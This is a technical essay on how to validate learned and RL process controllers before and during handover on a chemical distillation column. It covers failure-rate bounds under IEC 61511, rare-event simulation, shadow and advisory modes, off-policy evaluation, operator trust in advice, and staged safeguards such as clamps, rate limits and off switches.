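Under clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, when the failure of an ordinary control system could start an accident, a risk analysis may not assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the US committee on the standard, reads out and explains the clause in a podcast. Most companies round the limit to 0.1 failures a year. HSE, the British safety regulator, gives the same limit for control systems that are not safety-related.

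Showing a rate this low would take 300,000 hours of running without a failure, or about 34 years. A single failure in that time would extend the test to about 54 years, because the upper limit after one failure is about 4.7/T. Ten identical columns could collect the hours ten times faster, but only if they ran the same version of the controller under similar conditions.

No plant has to run this test, because the clause only limits what a plant may assume and requires no measurement. Marszal considers the figure very pessimistic for ordinary loops, because at that rate a small plant with 100 of them would have ten dangerous failures a year. The committee argues, in part, that anyone who claims a lower rate is treating the loop as a SIL 1 safety function and should design it as one. Engineers also often change ordinary loops without a formal review, which adds human error to the hardware failures.

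The same figure of 0.1 failures a year could be optimistic for a learned controller. Marszal's confidence in it comes from statistics on hardware failures, but a learned controller can also make a bad decision when its hardware is working. After 840 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 31 a year, about 300 times the usual assumption.

### When the failure rate changes

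The 3/T bound holds only if future conditions resemble those in the trial. The 840 hours ran from 17 January to 21 February, so they provide no evidence about how the controller performs in summer heat. The following year was a better test because it included seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed.

A long record may include little operation under a particular condition. Suppose a column receives an unusual feedstock for two weeks a year. Four years without a failure include only 56 days on that feedstock, which rule out only rates above one failure in about 19 days. If the plant then switches to that feedstock permanently, the controller could fail that often despite its four-year record.

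Retraining restarts the count, because the new version may respond differently. If the team retrained the controller halfway through the four years, the current version has run for two years without a failure, and the upper limit on its failure rate is one in eight months.

The plant can also change while the controller stays the same. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) uses data from 35 days in which a model predictive controller worked acceptably. By the 3/T rule, this would rule out a failure rate above about one every 12 days. The controller was then tested with changes such as a temperature one degree below the value it requested, which can happen when a system has unmodelled losses. The changes took effect on the third day, and from then on the controller no longer performed acceptably.

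### Importance sampling

A simulator can run many years of operation in a short time, but plain random simulation is still slow for rare failures. Beck and Zuev (2015) explain in *Rare Event Simulation* that if a failure has probability P in each run, the typical relative error after N runs is about 1/√(NP). Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs. At one second each, that is more than three years on one processor.

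Importance sampling makes the dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let u be the disturbances in one run, p(u) their assumed probability on the plant, and q(u) their probability in the test. Then

P ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(u)/q(u) over all runs that fail

For example, suppose the butadiene column's two level sensors freeze together in one shift in 1,000, and the feed jumps in one shift in 100, independently of the sensors. An engineer simulates 1,000 shifts and gives each fault a probability of one half. About 250 shifts contain both faults, and in 100 of those the level reaches the shutdown limit. Each of these failures has a weight of

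(0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004

so P is about 100 × 0.00004/1,000, or four in a million shifts. The typical error is about 10%. Plain simulation would need about 28 million shifts for the same accuracy.

The method works badly if the engineer makes the wrong faults more common. Suppose the steam valve also sticks in one shift in 10,000, and this always causes a shutdown. If the engineer leaves that frequency unchanged, there is a 90% chance that the valve never sticks in the 1,000 simulated shifts. In that case, the estimate stays at four in a million, with the same small estimated error, although the true figure is 104 in a million. Beck and Zuev warn that a poor choice of q can ruin the estimate.

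One way to choose q is to start from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to a system failure. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) applies this to a realistic system from the nuclear industry. The method can direct the simulation towards combinations that an engineer might overlook, provided they are in the tree.

### Subset simulation

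Subset simulation breaks one rare event into several more common ones. To estimate how often the column level reaches 85%, an engineer first simulates 1,000 shifts with ordinary random disturbances and keeps the 100 with the highest peaks. Suppose these all went above 58%. The program then makes small random changes to their disturbances, using a rule that preserves the assumed probability distribution, and rejects any change that brings the peak back below 58%. This produces 900 new shifts above 58%. The highest tenth of the new set might exceed 63%, and the program repeats the procedure from those shifts.

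If a tenth of the shifts pass each threshold, and the sixth threshold is 85%, the probability of passing 85% is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This estimate takes 5,500 runs. By Beck and Zuev's formula, its typical error is about half the estimated value, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000. Plain simulation would need about 800 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

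Here, too, the search can miss a kind of failure. The shifts with the highest levels in the first round may all involve feed surges, and small changes to a feed surge may never produce a stuck valve. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several separate ways.

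In a variant called splitting, the program restarts each promising run from the moment it crossed the threshold, with new random disturbances. This saves computing time, but the new runs inherit the original's fixed properties, such as how much the valve sticks, so splitting alone cannot account for uncertainty about those properties.

### Adaptive stress testing

An engineer may first want to know which failure is most likely. In adaptive stress testing, a second program uses RL to choose disturbances that make the controller fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the program receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. With a suitable reward, the program's best strategy is to choose the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

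The search program doesn't need access to the simulator's internals, which helps when a vendor keeps its model secret. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box that returns the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies the same approach to neural networks that steer by camera images, where the disturbances are changes to the images. On the column, the program could change the sensor readings instead.

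In the importance sampling example, a successful search would report the stuck steam valve (probability one in 10,000) ahead of the frozen sensors and feed jump (one in 100,000). The engineer could then sample the stuck valve more often and correct the estimate for this.

But the most likely failure accounts for only part of the total probability of failure. If 50 other sequences each have a probability of one in 20,000, together they are 25 times as likely as the stuck valve. The 2018 formulation also assumes that disturbances at different times are independent, so it can underestimate the probability of failures with a shared cause.

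### Results from ships and simulated reactors

The newest application is in shipping. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a program to steer several ships into the path of a vessel with automatic collision avoidance. The program could observe only part of the simulated system, so they gave it a memory of earlier observations. It worked in different traffic situations, and it still worked after they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. Engineers at a plant could likewise reuse a search program each time they retrain the controller, perhaps after training the search program further.

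Sitorus and colleagues count a system as safe if a finite search finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. Finding no failure in a search is much weaker evidence than a low estimate, because the search method may have been poor. The 3/T bound doesn't apply to such a search, since the search program chose the disturbances instead of drawing them at random.

For chemical processes, the closest work uses forward-flux sampling, a form of splitting that came from molecular simulation. Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues, in *Path-Sampling and Machine Learning for Rare Abnormal Events*, applied it to a simulated polystyrene reactor under PID control, where random variation in the feed could cause an unsafe hot state or an unproductive cold one. They trained a model on these runs to predict the chance of reaching either state, and used its predictions to trigger alarms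 and automatic corrections.

In 100 simulations, the reactor never reached the unsafe state under a version with six alarm levels, but reached it twice under a version with four. 100 runs are too few to rank the two versions, because zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure probability of up to about 3%. A later comparison used about 75 batches of 200 simulations. Correcting the flow of monomer, the raw material for the plastic, led to about 77% fewer unsafe events than correcting the flow of the chemical that starts the reaction.

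These figures don't predict how often a real reactor would fail, because Sudarshan and colleagues chose the size of the feed variation by trial and error so that the simulation produced enough rare events to study. That is reasonable for designing alarms, but estimating a particular plant's failure rate would require measurements of its feed.

The group's earlier paper, *Understanding Rare Safety and Reliability Events Using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2021), gives clearer numbers on failure rates. Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues simulated a simpler reactor that could drop from a hot, productive state to a cold one. They set temperature thresholds every 70 K from 650 K down to 370 K. In one case without a controller, the temperature fell through 650 K about 0.0089 times a minute, and 0.34% of those falls continued to 370 K. Multiplying the two gives about 0.00003 transitions a minute, or one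 in about 23 days.

Direct simulation was too slow to produce a figure for this case. In three cases with more frequent transitions, direct simulation and forward-flux sampling agreed to within about 20%. Forward-flux sampling cut the time needed to find rare transitions from weeks to minutes, but the lowest rate in this set is still about 180 times the IEC 61511 figure.

The researchers also tested the reactor with a temperature controller. When the controller was at its strongest setting, no simulated run got from 440 K to 370 K, so the researchers raised the last threshold to 390 K and added smaller steps. With roughly 100 runs per step, zero successes would show only that the chance of completing the step is below about 3%.

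### How the assumptions affect the answer

All of these methods estimate how often the simulated plant fails under an assumed distribution of disturbances. More computing reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct any error in the simulator or the assumed distribution.

The 2021 reactor was extremely sensitive to both. When the average time that material spends in the reactor fell from 0.53 to 0.50 minutes, transitions became about 110 times as frequent. A flow error of about 6% would shorten the time by the same amount, and the tank in the section on simulators had a flow error of 5%. Doubling the variance of the feed noise from 0.04 to 0.08 makes the typical swing in the feed only about 40% larger, but it makes transitions about 12 times as frequent, according to the formula that Sudarshan and colleagues fitted to their results.

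A plant's estimate of a fault's frequency is often much less accurate than that. The following invented example uses simulator estimates of how often each fault on the column leads to a shutdown.

| Fault | Assumed frequency | Share that ends in a shutdown | Shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump trips | 2 a year | 1% | 0.02 |
| Steam supply fails | 1 in 2 years | 2% | 0.01 |
| Shared sensor connection blocks | 1 in 20 years | 80% | 0.04 |

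The total is 0.07 shutdowns a year, or one every 14 years. If the connection actually blocks once every two years, ten times as often as assumed, its contribution rises to 0.4 and the total to 0.43, or one shutdown every two years and a few months. The original estimate would then be about six times too low. The same error in the frequency of steam failures would only slightly more than double the total, because they contribute less to it. If a failure requires two independent faults, and both assumed frequencies are ten times too low, its estimated rate is a hundred times too low.

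Plant records may not reveal such an error. Five years without a blocked connection rule out only rates above 0.6 a year, so the true rate could be one blockage every 20 years or one every two years. The team should therefore repeat the calculation with each uncertain frequency ten times higher. If the team used importance sampling and enough of the existing runs contain the fault, it needs no new simulations, because the assumed frequencies affect only the weights.

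### What independent safety layers change

People often reply that the controller doesn't need such strong proof because other equipment will stop an accident, and this is largely right. Suppose the owner accepts a dangerous overpressure on the column once in 1,000 years. The table shows how often the controller may then cause a pressure upset, and how much trouble-free running would demonstrate that rate. The operator's failure rate is the one HSE describes as typical for a well-designed system.

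| Protection behind the controller | Upsets allowed | Trouble-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Shutdown system that fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10 years | 30 years |
| The same shutdown system, and an operator who fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10 | 1 a year | 3 years |

With both layers, a record of four clean years would be enough, but 840 hours would not.

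Every upset the controller causes uses up some of the margin these layers provide, and so do other faults, so the acceptance criteria should cap the shutdowns it may cause. If pump trips and cooling failures already cause 0.8 pressure upsets a year, the controller may add only 0.2, and demonstrating that would take 15 years of operation without a pressure upset caused by the controller.

HSE says designers of a safety system should have considered how often failures of the ordinary controls will require it to act. HSE treats a safety system as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year. After 840 hours of testing without an upset, the controller could still be causing up to 31 upsets a year. At that rate, with an operator who misses one in ten, the shutdown system would have to act about three times a year, so a design based on low demand would no longer be valid.

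The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. If the shutdown system's level sensor shares a blocked connection with the controller's sensors, the chance that the shutdown fails in that upset is close to 1, however reliable it is on average.

Failures provide evidence much faster than clean running does. Under the column's acceptance criteria, the project ends if the controller causes a second shutdown. If the controller's true rate were one shutdown in ten years, two in the first year would happen in only about one in 200 such trials, so the team would have good reason to reject that rate. A first year with no shutdowns would rule out only rates above three a year.

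## Running the controller in shadow and advisory mode

Shadow mode and advisory mode let engineers collect evidence about a controller on the real plant before it controls anything by itself. Both are much safer than closed-loop control, but their results are easy to overrate.

### Setting up shadow mode

The safest arrangement is a read-only connection to the DCS, which gives the controller every reading but no way to move a valve. Another arrangement also tests the outgoing connection. At the two cooling sites described earlier, Luo and colleagues' program sent recommendations to the site's control system, which ignored them until an operator flipped a switch.

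For each decision, the log should hold the readings as the controller received them, the controller's version, the move it computed, and the move that the operator or old controller made. The log should record the controller's outputs before the DCS clips them. If the controller repeatedly outputs a bottom valve position of 85% and the DCS limit is 70%, a log of clipped outputs would show only 70%, which looks acceptable.

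The log needs to record the valve position the controller intends as well as the position after the speed limit is applied. Suppose the bottom valve is at 40% and the controller computes a target of 46%. If the software measures the one-point limit from the real valve position, the log shows a request for 41% every minute and never shows 46%. If it measures the limit from the controller's own last output, the request reaches 46% in six minutes. The level doesn't respond, because the real valve hasn't followed, and a controller that reacts to the level may keep raising its request.

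Four weeks of one-minute decisions give about 40,000 records. If none breaks a limit, the 3/T rule rules out only violation rates above about one in nine days. The team should also keep going until the log covers low and high feed, hot and cool days, and a few real sensor faults. For the butadiene column, the checks might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Check | Condition for moving to advisory mode |
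|---|---|
| Limits | No intended valve position outside the permitted range |
| Size and frequency of moves | Total valve travel per day at most 1.5 times the old controller's, or an explanation that the process engineer accepts |
| Bad data | Every gap of more than two minutes triggers the fallback signal, and no shorter gap causes a move of more than 1 point |
| Disagreements | Experts have reviewed the 200 largest and all those near a limit, and found none that could have caused a shutdown |

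Shadow mode is especially good at finding data problems, because real plant data contain faults that nobody thought to simulate. Luo and colleagues' software filled short gaps in the data with recent readings and detected many faults automatically. They noticed others only by watching the software closely, or when the site stopped using it and went back to the old rules.

### The missing response

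In shadow mode, the plant follows the old controller. Suppose the learned controller would set the column's bottom valve 1 percentage point too far closed. The old controller holds the level near 50%, so the log shows a steady disagreement of 1 point, which a reviewer could easily dismiss. If the learned controller were in charge and the error persisted, the level would rise by 0.1 points a minute and pass the soft limit of 55% after 50 minutes. The learned controller might instead react to the rising level and stabilize it at 51%. Shadow mode can't show which would happen, because the old controller keeps the level from rising.

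Replaying old records has the same gap. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* tested a predictive controller for a drum that heats and moistens tobacco. At each step, the controller chose new settings based on the recorded state, and its own model predicted the next state. The software then discarded the prediction and continued from the next recorded state, so errors could not build up.

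In a replay of 16 batches, the temperatures and moisture predicted under the controller's moves stayed closer to their targets than the recorded ones. The comparison used the process capability index, the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations. But a model's predictions leave out random noise that real measurements contain. If noise makes up three quarters of the variance, leaving it out halves the standard deviation and doubles the index, even if the controller changes nothing. The optimiser also seems to adjust the moisture of the incoming tobacco, which no controller can set. The replay shows that the controller's moves are plausible, but it is weak evidence that they would improve the tobacco.

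Plans for shadow mode sometimes expect too much from it. Researchers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built *LC-Opt* on a model of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer. In simulation, their best RL controller kept the servers within their temperature range 96% of the time, compared with 77% for conventional rules, and the cooling towers used 13% less power. The researchers plan four phases:

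1. training in the simulator, together with the development of safety limits
2. tests on a small physical cooling rig
3. shadow mode in a real data centre
4. limited, supervised control of non-critical equipment, before wider use

When the plan was published, testing on the rig was still the next step, so neither shadow mode nor control of a data centre had begun. According to the plan, shadow mode will let operators "verify performance on real-world data without any risk". Operators could use it to check the controller's limits, timing and handling of real sensor data, but not the 96% or the 13%, because the temperatures and power use would still be those of the existing controls.

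### When 95% agreement means little

What it means for a controller to agree with the operators 95% of the time depends on how the team defines agreement. On the column, that rate leaves 72 disagreements among the day's 1,440 decisions, one per minute. If agreement means the same steam valve position, the controller could reach the required 5% steam saving only by shutting off the steam in all 72 of those minutes. If it means a position within 2 percentage points, a controller that always sets the valve at 43% where operators use 45% would agree every time and use roughly 4% less steam.

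The score is just as poor a measure of risk. If the feed fails for 20 minutes during a 30-day trial, a controller could get every decision in those minutes wrong and still score 99.95%, because they make up only about 0.05% of all decisions.

Experts should review disagreements between the two controllers in order of their possible consequences, starting with large moves and states close to a limit. They should see the readings and both moves without knowing which controller chose which move. Reviewing some cases where the controllers agree is also useful, because a frozen sensor can mislead both.

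Some disagreements with the existing controls will turn out to be improvements, and a score based on agreement would penalize them. At one cooling site, the old rules kept a fixed temperature setpoint for the water that carries heat away from the chillers. Luo and colleagues' program usually chose colder water, which increased the load on the cooling towers but reduced the chillers' load and total power use.

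### Estimating a controller's value from old records

The statistical method mentioned at the start, which weights the old controller's records to judge a new one, is called importance weighting. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the formula for rewards. With costs instead, it is

estimated cost = (1/n) × the sum of [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × c over all n records

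x stands for the readings, a for the move the old controller made, and c for the cost that followed. μ(a|x) is the probability that the old controller makes move a given readings x, and π(a|x) is the same probability for the new controller.

Suppose that, in one state, the old controller sets the steam valve to 45% nine times out of ten and to 43% otherwise. The cost is 10 at 45% and 8 at 43%. The new controller would always choose 43%. Of 1,000 records from this state, about 100 show 43%. Each of these gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 900 get a weight of zero. The estimated average cost of the new controller is 100 × 10 × 8/1,000 = 8, which is correct even though the new controller has never run.

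*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) states that this estimate is right on average only if the old controller has some chance of making every move the new one might make. If the old controller always chooses 45%, every weight is zero and so is the estimated cost, which gives an untried move a perfect score. In general, the estimate is off by the expected result of the untried moves, which is what the owner wants to know.

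Suppose a controller makes the same move as the old one in 95% of states, where each decision costs 10. The estimate is 9.5, an apparent saving of 5% that comes only from the disagreements. If the other 5% of decisions really cost 4 each, the true average is 9.7, a small improvement. If they cost 30 each, the true average is 11, which is worse than before. The records are the same in both cases. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n removes the false saving, but the estimate is then 10, which is just the old controller's cost in the states where both agree.

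The formula covers single decisions. A valve movement also affects later readings, so evaluating a whole eight-hour shift means multiplying the ratios for all 480 one-minute decisions. If the two controllers disagree at random in 5% of minutes, the chance that a recorded shift contains no disagreement is 0.95⁴⁸⁰, or about one in 50 billion. Real disagreements cluster, so some shifts would contain none, but these would mainly be quiet shifts.

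Research on evaluating a new policy from the logs of an old one that never varies comes largely from recommendation systems. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes existing methods as severely ineffective in this case and instead uses the randomness in what people click, which has no equivalent in a valve. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) combines records from several domains, which might suit an owner with several similar columns under different control rules.

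The direct remedy is to make the old controller vary its moves at random. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), choosing uniformly among all moves is the best design when nothing is known about the new policy, but it can cause undesirable moves and very uncertain estimates. A plant could accept random changes of half a point, but these would support estimates only for controllers that stay within half a point of the old one.

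Human operators naturally vary their moves, which makes their records more useful than those from a controller that follows fixed rules. However, an operator may have cut the steam because a pump sounded wrong. If the records don't include the noise, the analysis will attribute whatever followed to the steam cut, even if the pump caused it.

In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) use shadow mode for training. Their agent learns beside a conventional controller and estimates in which states it would outperform that controller. They also test two ways of choosing which one acts, so their "shadow mode" is not purely passive.

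### BCOOLER's unit tests

Google, DeepMind and Trane developed the cooling program BCOOLER without an accurate simulator. They had less than a year of records, which came from rules that always responded to the same situation in the same way.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes for each combination. The program discards combinations predicted to break a limit. From the rest, it normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. The quality of these choices therefore depends on whether the networks have learned what each setting does.

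Many settings hardly changed in the old records, so a network could predict recorded energy use with a low average error from the weather and the cooling demand alone. A network that did not use the settings as predictors was useless for choosing between them.

The engineers exposed this with unit tests that each checked the predicted effect of a single setting. One test used records from similar weather, which showed that two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW), and less at 800 tons. The engineers took a record with two chillers running, changed only the number of chillers to one, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change. Early models predicted no change.

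The team collected a few dozen such relationships and generated many tests from them. To repair the models, they reduced the 176 available measurements to 50 and gave groups of predictions their own inputs, accepting that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The models still predicted the effect of the condenser pumps incorrectly until the team trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, where 5% of decisions were deliberate experiments, and discarded about ten times as much data from the old rules. In the end, they left the number of chillers to handwritten rules, because that choice required looking two hours ahead.

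The average scaled error over all tests became the main basis for deciding whether to install a new model. An average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model has no error on 49 of 50 tests and an error of 2 on the other because it ignores one pump. Its average error is 0.04, which is better than that of a model with an error of 0.1 on every test. A model should therefore have to pass every test of a setting that could cause harm. The expected values can also be wrong, since they came partly from the same limited records.

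The column's team could write similar tests. If the steam valve opens by 1 point and nothing else changes, the model should predict a falling level and higher steam use. These tests take little enough effort to repeat after every retraining. BCOOLER's team needed them before its live trial because shadow mode would not have revealed the effect of a single setting.

### What advisory mode adds

In advisory mode, some of the controller's moves reach the plant, as when operators at ENEOS Materials entered the recommended values. The log also needs to include the time of each recommendation, the value the operator entered, the delay before entering it, and the reason for any change from the recommended value.

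*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a combustion system that ran in advisory mode at four Chinese coal-fired power plants. A learned program recommended valve and air-flow settings, and operators adjusted the boiler accordingly. At Nanning, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% in tests at three power levels. The tests lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours and compared the best result with the starting value. If efficiency happened to be low at the start, it might have recovered without the advice, and an operator who knows that a test is under way may pay closer attention. The results do show that operators could follow the advice for an hour and that the boiler responded well.

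Following advice for months is harder. Google gave its data-centre operators a recommendation system in 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, which led Google to develop direct control. The column's controller would produce 480 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, far more than anyone could consider properly.

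Slowing the advice down changes the controller under test. In the earlier delay example, the loop was stable as long as its gain times its delay stayed below 1.57. With a gain of 0.5 per minute and a delay of 1 minute, the product is 0.5, well within the limit. If an operator takes another 4 minutes to enter each value, the product rises to 2.5 and the level swings more and more widely, so a controller that works well without the added delay would look dangerous.

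### Two controllers in one record

Operators also follow some recommendations and not others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe the result as a mixture:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × the person's usual policy

where θ is the share of the time that the person follows the advice. They prove that even rare departures from the advice can make the mixture much worse than either policy alone.

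Suppose the column's controller recommends cutting steam by 2 points and opening the bottom valve by 2 points more, because less liquid will boil off. The operator likes the steam saving but distrusts the valve change, and enters only the steam cut. The level then rises by 0.2 points a minute and exceeds its soft limit after 25 minutes, whereas either controller would have held it steady.

Some of *LC-Opt*'s simulations show a similar effect. The old rules kept the servers in their temperature range 77% of the time, and learned control of the whole system did so 84% of the time. When learned control ran only the cooling towers and the old rules ran the rest, the figure was 45%. With another training method, the same combination reached 79%, so the drop depends on the particular controllers.

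One response is to design the advice for people who won't always follow it. The algorithm in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) learns how often a person complies and adjusts its recommendations accordingly. This makes sense for a system that will only ever advise, but it is a drawback for a controller that will later run in closed loop, because the best advice for an operator who follows only some of it may be the wrong action when every recommendation is carried out.

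The column trial would be better with planned periods in which the operator follows all advice except unsafe advice. If each recommendation independently has a 90% chance of being accepted, only about 12% of sequences of 20 will be accepted in full. Without these periods, the trial will include few stretches in which the controller has to respond to the results of its own moves.

### How people treat advice

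Experiments with plant operators are scarce. The closest is *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), in which people from various backgrounds handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control failed and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. AI advice could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but participants who relied on it too much could lose track of what the plant was doing.

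Figures on how often people accept correct and incorrect advice have to come from other fields. Researchers call rejecting correct advice disuse and accepting incorrect advice misuse (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*). *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that people in a simulated manoeuvring task followed correct advice 75.3% of the time and incorrect advice 56.6% of the time. Making the system's reasoning more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed incorrect advice.

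If operators behaved like this with a controller that makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, they would carry out about 28 of the wrong ones and reject about 235 good ones. Wrong recommendations would make up 3.8% of those carried out, only slightly less than the 5% the controller issued, and more than 90% of the rejected recommendations would be correct. The rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of the controller's error rate.

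Operators' rejections can reveal information that the controller lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where workers used smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended because some goods could be folded, which the algorithm didn't account for. They also cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer in which merchants overrode 71% of recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall, but increased it for newer products, about which the software had little data. An operator may similarly know about a leaking valve that no sensor detects, so the reasons for rejections are worth reviewing every week.

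A run of good advice can make people careless. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. Months of advisory mode with a good controller would build the same kind of trust, although reading mammograms is a different job and 12 of the 40 later suggestions were wrong, far more than a plant would tolerate.

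Technical tests of the advice can't measure this. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models in industry, says that automation bias and loss of trust require studies with operators and a review of the particular site. The column's team could run a small study on a training simulator by mixing in a few wrong recommendations and counting how many the operators accept. The result also affects the safety requirements, because the Japanese guideline's table is less strict in places when a person confirms each output. A team shouldn't use that concession if its operators approve most of the wrong moves.

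## Handing over control in steps

In closed-loop mode nobody approves each move, so the limits and switches around the controller have to contain its mistakes until a person notices them. Plants therefore usually give the controller a little authority for a few hours at a time at first, and add more as the results come in.

### Google's move to direct control

Google's data-centre operators began receiving recommendations in 2016, and by 2018 a program in the cloud was setting the cooling equipment directly. According to Gamble and Gao, the program read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted actions to the data centre.

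The system had eight safeguards. The program discarded any action whose effect it could not predict with confidence. The chosen action was then checked against limits the operators had defined, and the local control system checked it again against its own limits. Google monitored the limits continuously and kept the cloud and the site in constant communication. If the program broke a limit, the system switched smoothly to a neutral state. The old rules remained available as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

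The double check catches a mistake in one of the lists, but a limit that nobody thought of will be missing from both. Google also deliberately kept the program within a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible energy savings, and planned to widen the range later. Gamble and Gao don't explain how Google would decide when to widen it, or how often the safeguards had to act.

This controller may not have used reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source showing that it used RL and not predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the RL algorithm in their own cooling trials as similar to the data-centre one. Both algorithms search over predicted results, so either could be called RL or predictive control. The safeguards would be much the same either way.

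### The first hours

Suppose the learned controller takes over the butadiene column with the level at 50%. The DCS clamps the controller's outputs, keeping them within a permitted range. The acceptance criteria allow the bottom valve anywhere from 20% to 70%, but for the first hours the team might allow only 2 points either side of its position at handover. This stops gross errors, such as an output of zero from a crashed calculation. A wrong position inside the range still gets through, but the level changes slowly. Each point of error in the bottom valve moves the level by 0.1 points a minute, so a valve 2 points too far closed takes 100 minutes to raise the level to the fallback limit of 70%, while one 20 points too far closed takes only 10. The width of the clamp therefore largely determines how long people have to notice a mistake.

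A **rate limit** protects against sudden moves. If the level sensor wrongly reads 90% for one minute, the controller may try to open the valve by 30 points. The DCS limits the move to 1 point per minute, and the controller reverses it at the next correct reading. A lasting error still moves the valve, 1 point at a time. The limit also slows down corrections. Closing a valve that is 10 points too far open takes 10 minutes, and the level drops another 5 points while it closes. A controller trained without the limit may respond to the falling level by commanding an even larger correction, and start an oscillation that never occurred in the simulator.

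A **bumpless transfer** is a switch between controllers without a jolt. The controller taking over starts from the valves' actual positions, and the tests before installation should have confirmed this in both directions. The transfer can be smooth even when the two controllers' intended valve positions are far apart. If the bottom valve stands at 40% and the learned controller's target is 52%, the valve will start moving gently and reach 52% twelve minutes later, unless a clamp stops it. The DCS can prevent this by blocking the handover when the intended and actual positions differ by more than, say, 3 percentage points.

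The old controller's effects also last for a while after the switch, so in the cooling trials Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover from their analysis. If the column is similarly slow, a one-hour trial will mostly reflect the condition the operators left it in.

The **heartbeat** is a signal that changes each time the controller computes a new move. If it stops changing for two minutes, it triggers the column's fallback. This catches a crashed program or a broken network connection, but not a program that keeps computing bad moves. It also misses a program that computes reasonable moves from old readings, so the readings need their own time stamps. The timer can't be shorter than the interval between moves. A program that acts every five minutes, like Google's, could be down for almost that long before this kind of heartbeat revealed it, so a fast process would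 need a separate check on the connection.

An **off switch** lets the operator respond to faults that no automatic check covers, such as a pump that sounds wrong. It works only if the operator notices the problem in time, feels free to press the switch, and can run the column by hand afterwards. Months of good performance by the controller make operators less likely to notice a problem in time and less able to run the column by hand.

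Starting with staffed hours, when an engineer is in the control room, helps people notice problems. But five day shifts cover only 40 of the week's 168 hours and leave out cold nights and weekends. The operators also hand over a column in good order each morning, so slow drift has only one shift to build up. If the controller's small errors raise the level from 50% by half a percentage point an hour, it ends an eight-hour shift at 54%, below its soft limit of 55%. It would reach the limit two hours later, but the operators take back control when the engineer goes home.

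Handing over one valve at a time makes a fault easier to trace, but it can't reveal faults in how the controller coordinates the two valves. It can also create new faults, as partial control did in the *LC-Opt* simulations, because the controller learned to move both valves. Each partial arrangement should therefore first be tested separately in the simulator. Some decisions may be better left out permanently. Luo and colleagues did not let their program choose the order in which the chillers start, because that order can change only every few weeks and the program looked about 15 minutes ahead.

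### The column at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented handover in a chemical plant took place on the real butadiene column at Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried and failed to automate this with its DCS and with advanced process control.

In August 2020, Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, began a trial of an RL algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The Japanese economy ministry subsidised the trial. Because of the pandemic, the two teams met online every week and first met in person at the final debriefing.

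The controller trained on a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) describes the simulator as built from the plant's design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. Both could be true if engineers fitted a design model to that data. The team then checked the controller against past data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They also checked it against live data, with veteran operators judging its instructions.

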